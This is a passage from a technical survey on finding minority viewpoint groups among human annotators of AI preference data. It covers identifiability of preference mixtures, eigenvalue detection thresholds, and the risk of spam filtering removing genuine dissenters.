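One scale may not be enough to describe how raters differ. Andreou and Sirivianos refitted the model on 212.9 million ratings from about 1.07 million raters, with two factors per user and note instead of one. The second factor improved predictions of held-out ratings, while a third added little. One axis again corresponded to left and right. They interpret the other as trust in institutions, based on where notes on different topics fall along it, but the evidence for this interpretation is weaker than the evidence for two axes. They showed that an additional rater factor learned from other topics helps predict ratings of notes about COVID and Ukraine, but they concede that this doesn't identify it as trust.

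The extra axis matters for finding minorities because people with the same politics can differ in how far they trust health agencies or official statistics. With a single factor, someone in the political centre who strongly distrusts institutions looks like a neutral rater. Andreou and Sirivianos also examined notes that had at least 100 ratings and barely divided people politically. X had published 71.5% of those nearest the middle of the extra axis and 11.7% of those furthest from it. The missing factor doesn't explain the whole gap, since the notes far from the middle also had low i_n in the two-factor model, and some may have been less helpful.

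### Do inferred groups match demographic ones?

In these studies, inferred groups match recorded traits best when both the trait and the material are political. For sexism labels, Mohammadi and colleagues found no significant association between the English clusters and gender, age, ethnicity, education or country. Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association), was 0.13 for ethnicity and below 0.07 for gender and age. With 348 annotators, a test on gender would detect only values above about 0.13, so the study could have missed weak associations.

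Researchers do find demographic differences when they look for them directly. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) examines labels on posts about a United States election and reports the association between annotators' ideology and whether they labelled a post as speculation (V = 0.27), hate speech (V = 0.17) or conspiracy (V = 0.06). In *The Ghost Annotator*, Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026) compared four language models with human annotators on four content-moderation datasets and found that the models consistently diverged more from some demographic groups than from others.

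Even with such differences, group membership is a weak predictor of how an individual will label. For a yes/no label, squaring V gives the share of the variance that group membership explains, so even the 0.27 is only about 7%. Mohammadi and colleagues cite a similar figure, about 8%, for demographic traits and sexism labels from *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025). That paper describes earlier findings on the subject as mixed.

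Mohammadi and colleagues take the weak match between clusters and demographics as a reason to group people by behaviour instead. The weak match does show that demographic records could not have produced the same clusters. But clusters formed at random, or by which batch of tweets people received, would also be unrelated to gender and age, so the weak match is no evidence that the clusters are viewpoint groups. *Are you sure?* (2025), which clusters annotators by how uncertain a language model is about their labels, instead treats a lack of demographic differences between clusters as a sign that the model is fair.

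## How much data it takes to see a small group

A developer may miss a small group because annotators gave too few answers, or because answers of that kind could not reveal the group however many they gave. A model is identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would determine its parameters uniquely. For a mixture of reward models, the parameters are each group's scores and its share of the annotators.

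### Different crowds with the same percentages

A dataset that records how often each output won each comparison, but not who gave which answer, cannot always reveal the groups. *On the Identifiability of Mixtures of Ranking Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives an example. In a concrete version, responses A and B each contain a joke, and C is plain. Someone who likes a response's joke prefers that response to C 80% of the time, and someone who dislikes the joke prefers C 80% of the time. The table shows three crowds that differ in who likes which joke.

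| Crowd | C beats A, or C beats B | Same annotator treats A and B alike against C | C chosen as best of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half like both jokes, half dislike both | 50% | 68% | 38.9% |
| Half like only A's joke, half only B's | 50% | 32% | 19.0% |
| Nobody has a preference | 50% | 50% | 33.3% |

Every crowd also splits evenly between A and B, so the pooled percentages are identical however many people answer. The crowds differ when the same person compares both A and B with C. People who like both jokes choose both over C 64% of the time and neither 4% of the time, which add up to the 68%. The crowds also differ when each person chooses one of all three responses. A developer can therefore get the missing information by linking answers to annotators or by asking questions with more than two options.

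### Results that seem to contradict each other

Researchers have reached apparently conflicting conclusions about whether comparisons can reveal groups, in large part because they make different assumptions about the data. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026, *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*) call mixtures of such models "notoriously difficult to analyze". The table compares the result of Zhang and colleagues with those of Chidambaram and colleagues, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2015, *Clustering and Inference From Pairwise Comparisons*), and Li, Wang and colleagues (2026, *MoPLEx*).

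| Work | Answers per person | Linked by annotator? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | One comparison is enough | No | Two groups are identifiable from five outputs up, apart from exceptional cases |
| Chidambaram and colleagues | One | No | A choice between two is not enough, but a choice among three is |
| Wu and colleagues | Several comparisons | Yes | Comparisons can sort most users into equal-sized groups |
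| Li and colleagues | One ranking | No | Rankings of fewer than 2k outputs cannot always identify k groups |

The positive result of Zhang and colleagues depends on having enough equations. Five outputs form 10 pairs, which give 10 percentages for nine unknowns: four score differences for each of the two groups, plus the minority's share. Four outputs would give only six percentages for seven unknowns. Having enough equations doesn't prove that the solution is unique, so the researchers used algebra software to confirm uniqueness for one case with five outputs. A theorem from algebraic geometry then extends the conclusion to almost all cases. The crowds with the jokes are exceptions because their groups mirror each other exactly. If scores were drawn at random from a continuous range, exact mirroring would have probability zero.

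This property is called generic identifiability, and it assumes the percentages are known exactly. In practice, the groups may barely change them. Suppose 80% of annotators slightly prefer B to A, with a score lead of 0.25, and 20% prefer A with a lead of 1. The average lead is zero, so a reward model with the average scores predicts that A wins 50% of the time. The true figure is 49.6%. It would take about 20,000 answers to this one comparison to reduce the standard error to the size of that gap, and the datasets described earlier often have one to four answers per comparison.

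Chidambaram and colleagues claim that binary comparisons are insufficient however large the dataset is. Their proof uses a crowd in which half the people have one set of preferences and half have the opposite, so every comparison splits evenly. This is one of the exceptional cases for two groups, but the problem is more common when any distribution of preferences is possible, as they allow.

Let p be the probability that someone with the majority's preferences chooses A. Someone with exactly opposite preferences chooses A with probability 1 − p. A crowd with 80% in the majority and 20% in the opposite minority chooses A with probability

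0.8p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.2 + 0.6p

Suppose 80% of a crowd chooses A with probability p, and the other 20% has exactly opposite preferences and chooses A with probability 1 − p. The crowd as a whole then chooses A with probability 0.8p + 0.2(1 − p), or 0.6p + 0.2. A crowd in which 60% hold the majority's preferences and 40% guess chooses A with the same probability, 0.6p + 0.4 × 0.5. Unlinked comparisons therefore cannot distinguish an exactly opposed minority of 20% from guessers who make up 40% of the crowd. Exact opposition would be a coincidence if there were only two or three distinct groups, but the ambiguity is normal when preferences vary smoothly, so that every view and its opposite have some supporters.

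For choices among three or more options, Chidambaram and colleagues rely on a theorem from econometrics showing that one choice from each of an unlimited number of people is enough to identify the whole distribution of preferences. The main conditions are that the score is a weighted sum of known features, that these features vary enough across questions, and that the questions people see don't depend on their preferences. The first condition is hard to meet because developers rarely have a complete list of the features that matter to annotators.

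A simulation tested the idea on users with three personalities, two of them exact opposites with 30% of the users each. Every user gave one answer. With two options, EM-DPO reached accuracies of 51.5% and 55.0% for the opposed personalities. With three options, it reached 58.4% for both, while accuracy for the remaining personality fell from 65.1% to 63.4%. Policies trained with known personalities reached between 71% and 77%, so the third option closed less than a third of the gap for the opposed pair. Some of this gain may come from the extra information in a choice among three options rather than two.

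### What linked comparisons add

A developer could estimate one person's preferences from that person's answers alone, given enough varied comparisons. Chidambaram and colleagues point out that the number of comparisons needed grows with the number of parameters in the reward model, which makes this impractical for large models. But a developer can pool answers from people in the same group, so each person needs to answer fewer questions.

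Wu and colleagues' algorithm does this for a fixed list of items. For each user and item, it counts how often the item won and subtracts how often it lost. Someone who prefers A to B, A to C and C to B gives A a net score of +2, C 0 and B −2. With 100 items, this replaces a mostly empty list of 4,950 possible comparisons with 100 far less noisy numbers. The algorithm then groups users with similar net scores and fits a Bradley-Terry model to each group.

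For r groups, m items and n users, the method needs roughly

r × max(m, n) × log m × (log n)²

comparisons per group, up to a constant factor. If there are about as many items as users, the number per user grows with r² and some power of log m.

The bound describes how the data requirement grows, but it isn't a practical estimate of how much data to collect. With two groups, 1,000 users and 1,000 items, the theorem's constant of 512 would require about 337,000 comparisons from each user, and the guarantee would still allow about 14% of each group to be misplaced. The constants in such proofs are usually far too cautious. More importantly, the theorem assumes groups of equal size whose scores are drawn independently, so it doesn't cover a 5% minority that shares most of the majority's preferences.

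### Longer rankings and MoPLEx

Li and colleagues study annotators who rank several responses instead of choosing between two. They use the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to rankings. In this model, an annotator picks the best response with probabilities proportional to exp(score), then picks the best of the remaining responses in the same way, and so on.

In one of their examples, a crowd has two equal groups, one ranking four responses A, B, C, D and the other B, A, D, C. A second crowd also has two equal groups, which rank them A, B, D, C and B, A, C, D. Rankings of any two or three responses have the same frequencies in both crowds. The crowds differ only in whether people who prefer A to B also prefer C to D, and a ranking of all four reveals this. Two comparisons, A against B and C against D, would also reveal it if the dataset recorded that the same person made both.

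Li and colleagues' clustering method, MoPLEx, treats each ranking separately, without linking it to the annotator's other answers. In this setting, they prove that a mixture of k groups is not identifiable from rankings of m responses when m is at most 2k − 1. Three groups would then require rankings of at least six responses. Chidambaram and colleagues needed only three options, but the two results cover different settings. Li and colleagues consider one fixed set of responses, to which each group can give any scores. The econometric theorem uses many different sets of responses, and a single rule links a person's scores across all of them.

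The proof also uses a special case in which every group gives the same score to all responses but one. Li and colleagues adapted it from *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models* (2016), which also shows that up to six groups are generically identifiable with eight responses, even though five groups fail the strict test because some different mixtures of them produce identical rankings. For comparisons alone, *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders* (2019) implies that two or more groups fail the strict test, however many responses there are. This is compatible with Zhang and colleagues' result that two groups are generically identifiable, which leaves the question open for three or more.

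Comparisons did worse in the experiments with MoPLEx than one would expect from the theorems. Li and colleagues represented each simulated response as a list of numbers, one for each group, and each group ranked responses by its own number. With three or four groups, even 100,000 comparisons gave inferred memberships that were barely better than random. Longer rankings raised the accuracy.

Perfect accuracy was impossible with one comparison per person. If the groups' numbers are unrelated, each wrong group agrees with any given choice half the time, so even a developer who knew every group's rule could assign only about 58% of comparisons correctly with three groups and 47% with four. The observed accuracies were well below those limits, at close to 33% and 25%, so the algorithm had not learned the rules. The theorem covers special cases, so it does not fully explain this failure. The fitting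 procedure may also have settled on poor solutions. With four groups, a ranking of four responses would raise the limit to about 94%, and five linked comparisons would raise it to about 95%.

Li and colleagues also tested MoPLEx on two text datasets. One contains rankings of four responses by four criteria, such as honesty and helpfulness, with each criterion treated as a group. The other contains comparisons from 12 demographic profiles.

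| Method | Correctly grouped, four criteria | Correctly grouped, 12 profiles |
|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 27.2% | 18.4% |
| EM-DPO | 26.9% | 18.3% |
| MoPLEx | 70.9% | 57.1% |

Random assignment would give about 25% and 8%. The test assigns each ranking to a group separately, whereas MaxMin-RLHF and EM-DPO were designed to combine all of an annotator's answers, so their low scores are weak evidence about how they perform when each annotator's answers are linked.

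The reason for MoPLEx's high scores is less clear. It lengthens each ranking by generating extra responses with a language model and placing them below the ones the annotator judged. It does this the same way for every annotator, so the extra responses add no information about the annotator's group. Li and colleagues prove that longer rankings make the groups identifiable, but their proof is for rankings in which any response, including a generated one, can reach the top part. In their training data, the generated responses are always at the bottom. The improvement is real on these datasets, but it may come from more stable training rather than from identifiability.

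### Methods without annotator identifiers

Some methods are designed only to detect that preferences are mixed, which is an easier task than finding the groups. Distributional preference learning, introduced by Siththaranjan and colleagues, gives each output a distribution of scores instead of one score. A wide distribution suggests that people disagree about the output, or that their choices depend on something missing from the model's inputs.

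A common version uses a bell curve with a mean r and a standard deviation s for each output. The probability that A beats B is then

Φ((r_A − r_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. If the means differ by 1 and both standard deviations are 1, A wins about 76% of the time. If the means differ by 2 and both standard deviations are 2, A also wins 76% of the time. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, prove the general version. Multiplying all means and standard deviations by the same positive number leaves every choice probability unchanged, as does adding a constant to all the means. Comparisons alone therefore cannot show how much people disagree in absolute terms. These changes leave the ratio of two standard deviations the same, so the proof doesn't rule out finding that one output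 is more divisive than another.

Fang and colleagues fix the scale by adding two yes/no labels for each response, one for whether its quality exceeds a low threshold and one for whether it exceeds a high threshold. Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1. If 84% of judgements put a response above 0 and 50% put it above 1, its mean and standard deviation are both 1. If only 69% put it above 0, the mean is still 1 but the standard deviation is 2. Their experiments used labels from other reward models or from language models acting as judges. Such labels can set a scale, but they may not reflect how much the original annotators disagreed.

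Even a correct standard deviation does not show whether people fall into separate groups. If 80% of people give a response a score of 0 and 20% give it 5, the mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 2. A response can have the same mean and standard deviation when tastes vary smoothly. A more flexible distribution might show two peaks, but without annotator identifiers a developer still couldn't tell whether the same people formed the smaller peak for each response.

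### When a group stands out from chance

When the data can in principle reveal a group, how visible the group is depends on its size, how consistent its members are and the number of answers. Random-matrix theory gives a rough rule for methods based on the covariance matrix.

Over 100 comparisons, the measured covariance of two people who guess will typically be about 0.1 above or below its true value of zero. Fifteen annotators form 105 pairs, and some sets of annotators will seem to agree by chance. These chance patterns produce eigenvalues of their own. The mathematicians Jinho Baik, Gérard Ben Arous and Sandrine Péché showed in 2005 that a real pattern separates from such noise only above a sharp threshold. For M annotators who all answer the same S comparisons, a group becomes visible roughly when

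its eigenvalue > √(M/S)

With 15 annotators and 100 comparisons, as in the hopper test by Chhan and colleagues, the threshold is 0.39. Suppose four annotators form a minority whose target is unrelated to the majority's. If each matches the minority's target 80% of the time, the group's eigenvalue is 4 × 0.6² = 1.44, well above the threshold. At 65%, the eigenvalue is only 4 × 0.3² = 0.36, too small to distinguish the group from noise. With 400 comparisons, the threshold falls to 0.19, low enough to detect the minority at either rate.

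This rule is approximate because the theorem describes very large crowds, where the threshold is sharp, while with 15 people the change is gradual. The formula also assumes that everyone's answers contain as much noise as pure guessing. Correcting for this lowers the threshold for the group with 65% consistency to about 0.35, which is too close to its eigenvalue of 0.36 for the rule to settle whether that group is detectable.

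A group that is barely visible is also hard to sort. When the minority's target is unrelated to the majority's, its members have zero weight in the leading eigenvector, and a developer has to find them in the second one. If λ is the group's eigenvalue, the squared cosine of the angle between the estimated eigenvector and the true one is approximately

(1 − M/(Sλ²)) / (1 + M/(Sλ))

This value is zero at the threshold and approaches 1 as data accumulate. It is 0.84 for the group with 80% consistency after 100 comparisons, but only 0.64 for the group with 65% consistency after 400. In the second case, some members' estimated weights could easily look like those of the majority.

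The rule can also be written in terms of the total number of answers, M × S. If a minority has a share f of the crowd and its members match their target with probability ξ, the total has to exceed

1 / (f × (2ξ − 1)²)²

| Minority's share | Total answers needed, 80% consistency | Total answers needed, 65% consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 27% (4 of 15) | 110 | 1,700 |
| 5% | 3,100 | 49,000 |
| 2% | 19,000 | 309,000 |

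Halving the minority's share quadruples the number of answers needed. Consistency matters more, since a drop from 80% to 65% multiplies that number by 16. These figures are minimums and assume that the minority's target is unrelated to the majority's. If the two targets are related, the second eigenvalue is smaller and detecting the group takes more data.

A developer could learn that a minority group exists long before being able to tell who is in it. The total number of comparisons needed to detect the group does not depend on how many people share the work, but sorting individuals depends on how many comparisons each person makes. In a crowd of 1,000, about three comparisons each would make a 5% minority with 80% consistency visible in the spectrum. But if the groups disagree on only two of someone's comparisons and that person chooses the minority's option both times, the probability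 that they belong to the minority is only 46%.

### Sparse answers

The calculations above assume that everyone answers every comparison. If people instead answer a random selection, a good approximation is to replace S in the threshold with the average number of comparisons that two annotators share.

For example, 15 annotators might answer 100 comparisons each. If they all answer the same 100, the threshold is 0.39. If each answers a random 100 from a pool of 1,000, two annotators share only 10 on average, and the threshold rises to 1.22. The four people with 80% consistency would then be barely visible, even though the developer had collected just as many answers. Giving everyone the same questions is therefore better for finding groups with this method than spreading the answers over a larger pool.

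With random assignment, two annotators in MultiPref would share two or three comparisons on average, and the threshold would be about 10. A minority with 80% consistency would then need around 27 members, or 12% of the crowd.

Missing answers are also harder to handle if they are not missing at random. Wu and colleagues assume that every comparison is equally likely to be missing, whatever the user would have answered. If people skip questions on which they hold unusual views, the remaining answers will make a minority look more like the majority.

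Methods that analyze individual outputs instead of whole comparisons can make better use of sparse answers. Suppose 20 outputs form 190 possible comparisons and each annotator answers 19 of them at random. On average, two annotators share only about two comparisons, but each judges every output about twice. The net scores used by Wu and colleagues can therefore compare the two annotators even where their questions differed. Chatbot feedback usually has new outputs for every prompt, so there is no fixed list of outputs to count. A mixture of reward models replaces the list with features that recur across prompts, such as length or politeness. The number of answers it needs then depends on how well the reward models learn those features.

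## Telling careless answers from a minority view

When a few annotators disagree with the majority, they may share a viewpoint or just be careless. Annotator weights alone can't distinguish these cases, because very different people can have the same weights.

### Different people with the same weights

Suppose a crowd contains 11 majority annotators, who each match their group's target 80% of the time, and four other annotators. The table shows four possibilities for the others, assuming unlimited comparisons. Each majority annotator has a weight of 0.30 in every case.

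| The other four annotators | Weight of each | How often two of them agree | Second eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess | 0 | 50% | 0 |
| Match an unrelated goal (π_c = 0.5) 80% of the time | 0 | 68% | 1.44 |
| Match the majority's own goal only 60% of the time | 0.10 | 52% | 0 |
| Match a goal that agrees with the majority's on 61% of comparisons 80% of the time | 0.10 | 68% | 1.33 |

Guessers and people who carefully pursue an unrelated goal both have a weight of zero. With 100 comparisons, sampling error moves each weight by about 0.05, so the gap of 0.30 is wide enough for a Gaussian mixture to find two clusters. The smaller cluster would contain the same four people whether they were guessing or carefully pursuing an unrelated goal.

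The last two rows show the same problem at a nonzero value. Four careless annotators who want the same thing as everyone else form a cluster at 0.10, and so do four careful annotators who want something partly different. A developer who treats every cluster as a viewpoint group would count the four careless annotators as a minority.

The second eigenvalue separates these cases because it depends on how much the four agree with one another. People with their own goal agree among themselves. Guessers agree with others no more than chance predicts, and sloppy members of the majority agree only as much as their weights predict.

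### Agreement that the weights don't explain

A developer can test a suspected group by comparing how often its members agree with each other to the rate predicted from the leading eigenvector. For annotators i and j, the predicted covariance is λ × v_i × v_j. For two of the four sloppy annotators, each with a weight of 0.10, this is 0.04, which means agreement on 52% of comparisons, and they do agree on 52%. Two careful annotators with the same weights have the same predicted rate but agree on 68%.

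Chance is unlikely to produce a gap that large, because over 100 comparisons the average agreement among four guessers is typically within about 2 percentage points of 50%.

This calculation holds only if the developer picked the four people for a reason other than their agreement, such as their weights. If the developer searched for people who agree, high agreement is partly a result of the search. Fifteen people can form 1,365 groups of four, and if all 15 guessed, the group with the highest agreement would probably reach about 56%.

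A developer who does not yet suspect a particular group can test the second eigenvalue against shuffled answers. The developer shuffles each person's answers separately and recalculates the eigenvalues. Shuffling preserves how often each person chose each position but removes all agreement beyond chance. After perhaps 1,000 repetitions, the developer checks how often the shuffled data gave a second eigenvalue at least as large as the real one. The test is slightly too strict because shuffling also breaks up the majority's shared pattern, which leaves more independent noise than the real data contain.

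A second eigenvalue that passes this test may also come from comparisons that some people find harder than others do. Suppose all 15 people have the same preferences. Eleven never make mistakes, while the accuracy of the other four rises evenly from 50% on the closest comparisons to 100% on the clearest. Because the four make their mistakes on the same close comparisons, any two of them agree on 66.7% of comparisons, rather than the 62.5% that their agreement with the majority would predict. The second eigenvalue is about 0.3. With several hundred comparisons, it would stand out from shuffled data even though the crowd has only one viewpoint. The eigenvalue's size therefore matters as well as its statistical significance.

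Preferences that vary smoothly in two respects also produce a second eigenvalue. If people care about both accuracy and brevity in varying proportions, the covariance matrix has rank two, but there may be no gap that divides them into groups. To claim that a group exists, the developer also needs to find a separate cluster in the second eigenvector.

### Splitting the data and repeating questions

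A developer can avoid the bias from searching by using a random half of the comparisons to choose the group and the other half to measure its agreement. With 50 comparisons in the second half, the average agreement among four guessers is typically between 47% and 53%, so 68% would still be strong evidence against guessing.

Stable membership in a cluster is much weaker evidence of a minority view, because careless annotators can be stable too. Someone who guesses throughout will have a weight near zero in both halves of the data, and a sloppy annotator will have a low weight in both. The members' agreement with each other also has to recur across the halves.

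Splitting the comparisons into random halves also hides changes in people's labels over time, which the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* calls "annotator drift" and lists among the problems of preference data. Splitting them by date would show whether a group existed throughout or only for part of the period, such as before the developer rewrote the instructions.

Asking the same question twice tests each person separately. Someone guessing between two options repeats their answer 50% of the time. Someone who matches their own target 80% of the time, with independent errors, repeats it 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), whether they belong to the majority or a minority. Repeated questions can therefore show that a person's answers follow a stable pattern, and the covariances show whether other people share it.

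Testing one person this way takes many repeats. Suppose a developer asks 20 questions twice and requires at least 14 matching answers. About 6% of guessers would pass, but only about half of the people who match their target 80% of the time would. Pooling repeats across a suspected group gives a clearer result, since four people provide 80 repeats.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* recommends repeating 5% to 8% of each person's questions, with at least 20 other questions in between, and collecting at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. Even the lowest number of repeats, 15, at the highest rate, 8%, requires about 190 questions per person. That is slightly more than the average in MultiPref and far more than the median in PRISM or Community Alignment, so developers would mostly have to collect new data for this test.

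A developer should repeat the kind of question on which the suspected group differs, because a person can answer randomly about greetings and consistently about politics. In PRISM, one annotator rated the same reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on a 100-point scale on different occasions. The researchers classified 44 cases in which an annotator gave the same exchange scores at least 15 points apart, and judged that in 25 of them the content gave no plausible basis for a preference. In PluriHarms, inconsistency varied more between harm themes than between annotators.

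Rewording a question is a harder test of an annotator's consistency than repeating it. Across three pairs of PluriHarms prompts that made the same request in different words, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave harm ratings of 100 and 0 to the two versions of a request about sabotaging a nuclear reactor. If a group's shared preference disappears when the wording changes, its members may have been reacting to particular words.

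Questions with a known answer can expose annotators who don't read the outputs. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) sorts labelling tasks by how much the answer depends on the labeller. Counting how often a name appears in a document has one correct answer, whereas identifying sexist language draws on people's beliefs and experiences. Careful annotators with a minority view should do well on the first kind of task and dissent only on the second. But passing these questions is weaker evidence of care than failing them is of carelessness. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* reports that inconsistencies persisted among annotators who had passed attention checks.

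### Habits that look like a viewpoint

All of these tests detect shared patterns, and careless annotators can share a habit. Suppose the four extra annotators always choose the longer output, and length is unrelated to what the majority wants. They agree with one another on every comparison, give the same answer when a comparison is repeated, and behave the same way in both halves of the data. Their eigenvalue is 4, slightly above the majority's 3.96, so the leading eigenvector would put all its weight on these four and none on the 11 careful annotators.

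Annotators who consistently choose longer outputs may want more detail, or they may be choosing by length out of habit, and both groups would give many of the same answers. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes a verbosity bias, in which longer answers merely look more helpful. To tell the groups apart, a developer could include outputs padded with repetition. Annotators who want detail should reject the padded outputs, while those who just pick the longer output will choose them. Very short response times would also suggest habit.

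Annotators who always choose the first output are easier to deal with. If everyone sees the outputs in the same order and the developer records which position each person chose, these annotators' answers never vary, so they have zero covariance with everyone else's. But if the developer shuffles the order once for everyone and records which system's output each person chose, these annotators will appear to share a preference. Shuffling the order separately for each person prevents this, because their recorded choices then look like independent guesses.

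Instructions can create agreement as well. Kraus and Kroll retell a cautionary tale about researchers who classified television programmes by violence and focused on getting labellers to agree. The labellers agreed, but the scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. If batches of annotators receive different instructions or training, each batch may form a group that reflects its instructions more than its members' views.

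People may also read the same instruction differently. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, and another emotionally supportive. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* points out that consistency checks can't detect this, because each person applies their own reading consistently. If the two annotators would agree once the developer explained the word, a clearer question would resolve the disagreement. If they would still choose differently, they may need different outputs. The researchers suggest interviewing annotators, which can reveal what a group's members think they are judging.

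### Dissenters removed as spam

The opposite error is to discard a real minority view as noise. Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, tested how often common spam filters do this. They needed datasets that still included known spammers and found only two suitable ones among the 22 they considered. In DICES-350, 123 people labelled chatbot conversations for safety, and the dataset's creators marked 19 of these annotators as spammers. The other was a survey of 207 online workers, 40 of whom its creators marked as spammers.

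Fleisig and colleagues ranked annotators with three methods and removed those with the lowest scores. The first, MACE, is a statistical model that estimates how often each person gives the true answer instead of spamming. The second, CrowdTruth, scores people by their agreement with others and adjusts for ambiguous items. The third scores people by their average Cohen's kappa with everyone else.

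On the survey, no method classified annotators more accurately than removing nobody. Removing a spammer raises the accuracy by the same amount that removing a genuine respondent lowers it, so at every cut-off the filters removed at least as many genuine respondents as spammers. On DICES-350, MACE and kappa did better than removing nobody at low cut-offs, and were most accurate when they removed 2% to 4% of annotators. But 4% of 123 annotators is only five people, so at least 14 of the 19 spammers would remain.

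Most of the filters also reduced the variety of opinions in the data as they removed more people, and CrowdTruth reduced it the most. Once more than about 5% of annotators were removed, every method moved the average label further from the average among genuine annotators. Fleisig and colleagues therefore recommend removing fewer than 5% of annotators based on their labels alone.

Part of the explanation is that the filters are designed for spammers who answer at random. Most of the real spammers answered much like everyone else, and those who stood out tended to repeat the same answer. When Fleisig and colleagues simulated spammers who answered at random, all three methods worked well. When the simulated spammers always gave the most common answer, CrowdTruth and kappa failed on both datasets, and MACE failed on the survey. Such spammers agree with the crowd, so they score higher than genuine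 dissenters.

Annotator weights are less vulnerable to constant answers, which have zero covariance with everything, but they also give careful dissenters low values. The spam labels in this study are imperfect because they came from the datasets' own quality checks, which partly relied on labelling behaviour. Some of the people marked as spammers may therefore have been genuine.

### Reliability scores that assume one true preference

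Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, apply a reliability score directly to preference training. They assume each comparison has one hidden true preference, which is either one of the outputs or a tie. For each annotator, they estimate a confusion matrix, which gives the probability of each answer for each possible true preference. They use expectation-maximization to infer the true preferences and the matrices together. An annotator's reliability is their average probability of giving the true answer.

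If the inferred truth follows the majority, this score can't separate a careful minority from guessers. Ignoring ties, an annotator whose goal is unrelated to the majority's gives the majority's answer half the time, whichever answer that is, so they have the same confusion matrix as a guesser and the same score of 0.5. Huang and colleagues say the hidden preference is a statistical summary and isn't meant to impose one correct answer, but their method learns only one preference per comparison.

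They then reduce the influence of contested comparisons on training. With their scaling constant at 1 and equally reliable annotators, a unanimous vote gets a training weight of 0.88 and a 3–2 vote gets 0.51. Divisive comparisons therefore push the policy less strongly towards the majority, which a minority might welcome, but they still push it in that direction. Comparisons with an inferred tie are dropped from training. The share of ties rose from 12% under simple vote-counting to 29% on MultiPref and 32% on a version of HelpSteer2. Some of these comparisons may be unclear to everyone, but others may be where viewpoint groups differ most.

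The trained models usually scored higher on two automated benchmarks. For example, with direct preference optimization on MultiPref, one model's win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user queries, rose from 43.7% to 46.6%. Each benchmark gives one overall win rate, which doesn't measure whether a minority gained or lost. The HelpSteer2 results also provide no evidence about individual reliability, because that dataset has no annotator identifiers and Huang and colleagues used each answer's position in the list of annotations instead.

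### Does filtering remove noise or permissive people?

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* reports in its abstract that removing inconsistent annotators flipped the majority's harm classification for 18.6% of prompts in PluriHarms.

The researchers measured inconsistency within themes such as privacy or self-harm. For each person and theme, they divided the variance of the ratings by the variance expected from a random selection of that person's ratings. A ratio near 1 means the person's ratings vary about as much within the theme as across all topics. The researchers then repeatedly drew five annotators per prompt and took a majority vote on whether its harm rating exceeded 50. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the more consistent half of annotators changed the result for 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it for 11.

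The paper doesn't explain how these counts lead to 18.6%. If the percentage combines both sets of flips, removing the less consistent half accounts for 17 of the 28, or about 11% of prompts.

The less consistent half also rated prompts 13 points less harmful on average, and the correlation between a person's inconsistency and their mean harm rating was −0.65. The researchers conclude that inconsistency biases the data towards permissive judgements. The filter may instead be removing people with a permissive viewpoint. Each theme contains different prompts, so someone who considers one privacy question harmless and another dangerous has a high variance without contradicting themselves. The flips show that the choice of annotators affects the result, but not that the removed ratings were noise. The researchers leave open whether filtering improves reward models.

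Filtering annotators by their answers to repeated questions would be fairer, because someone who answers the same question in two different ways is less likely to be drawing a careful distinction. PluriHarms has no repeated questions.

### Using annotators' backgrounds

*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) uses a record of each annotator's background, which MACE does not use, to remove spam while keeping disagreement between groups. Where MACE assumes one true answer per item, NUTMEG assumes one per item for each group, such as each age group. Each person either gives their own group's answer or ignores the item and follows a personal spamming habit, and the model estimates how likely each person is to spam. Careful dissent shared by a group then counts as that group's answer, while dissent that nobody else in the group shares counts as spam.

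Ivey and colleagues tested the model on 150 simulated annotators, 20% of them in a minority, with five labels for each of 500 items. Its estimates of how seriously annotators answered correlated at 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE. It recovered most of the minority's true answers, although its accuracy for the minority fell by about 4% on average as the spam rate rose from 0 to 25%. When the groups rarely disagreed, it overestimated their disagreement, which is a mild form of detecting a minority view that doesn't exist.

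Small groups needed many more labels per item. When the minority made up 30% of annotators, five labels per item were enough to infer its answers with 92% accuracy. When it made up 10%, even 15 labels per item were not enough to reach that accuracy. If annotators are assigned at random, about 59% of items with five labels have no answer from a 10% minority, as do about 20% of items with 15 labels. Ivey and colleagues suggest making sure that each group labels enough items, but a developer can do this only if they know in advance who belongs to each group.

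Results on real data were mixed. Ivey and colleagues tested NUTMEG on ratings of politeness and offensiveness from people whose gender, age, race and education were on record. Models trained on NUTMEG's labels predicted each group's politeness ratings better than models trained on majority votes or on all the individual ratings. For offensiveness, the methods did not differ significantly, possibly because people's backgrounds had little to do with their ratings.

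NUTMEG needs group labels, so it can't find a minority without them. Ivey and colleagues suggest that groups inferred from behaviour could replace the recorded ones, but they haven't tested this. In principle, NUTMEG could also check the inferred groups. If a clustering method had grouped four guessers together, the model should find no shared answers and rate all four as spammers. It wouldn't catch four people who always chose the longer output, because their answers would agree.

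### Why detecting adversaries needs outside information

*Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (Traganitis and Giannakis, 2021) addresses a related ambiguity in deliberate sabotage. It divides annotators into an honest group and a group that tries to corrupt the results. Honest annotators make independent errors, so their agreement rates have a low-rank pattern, as with annotator weights. Adversaries may coordinate in any way. The method separates the groups by looking for annotators whose agreement rates fit together.

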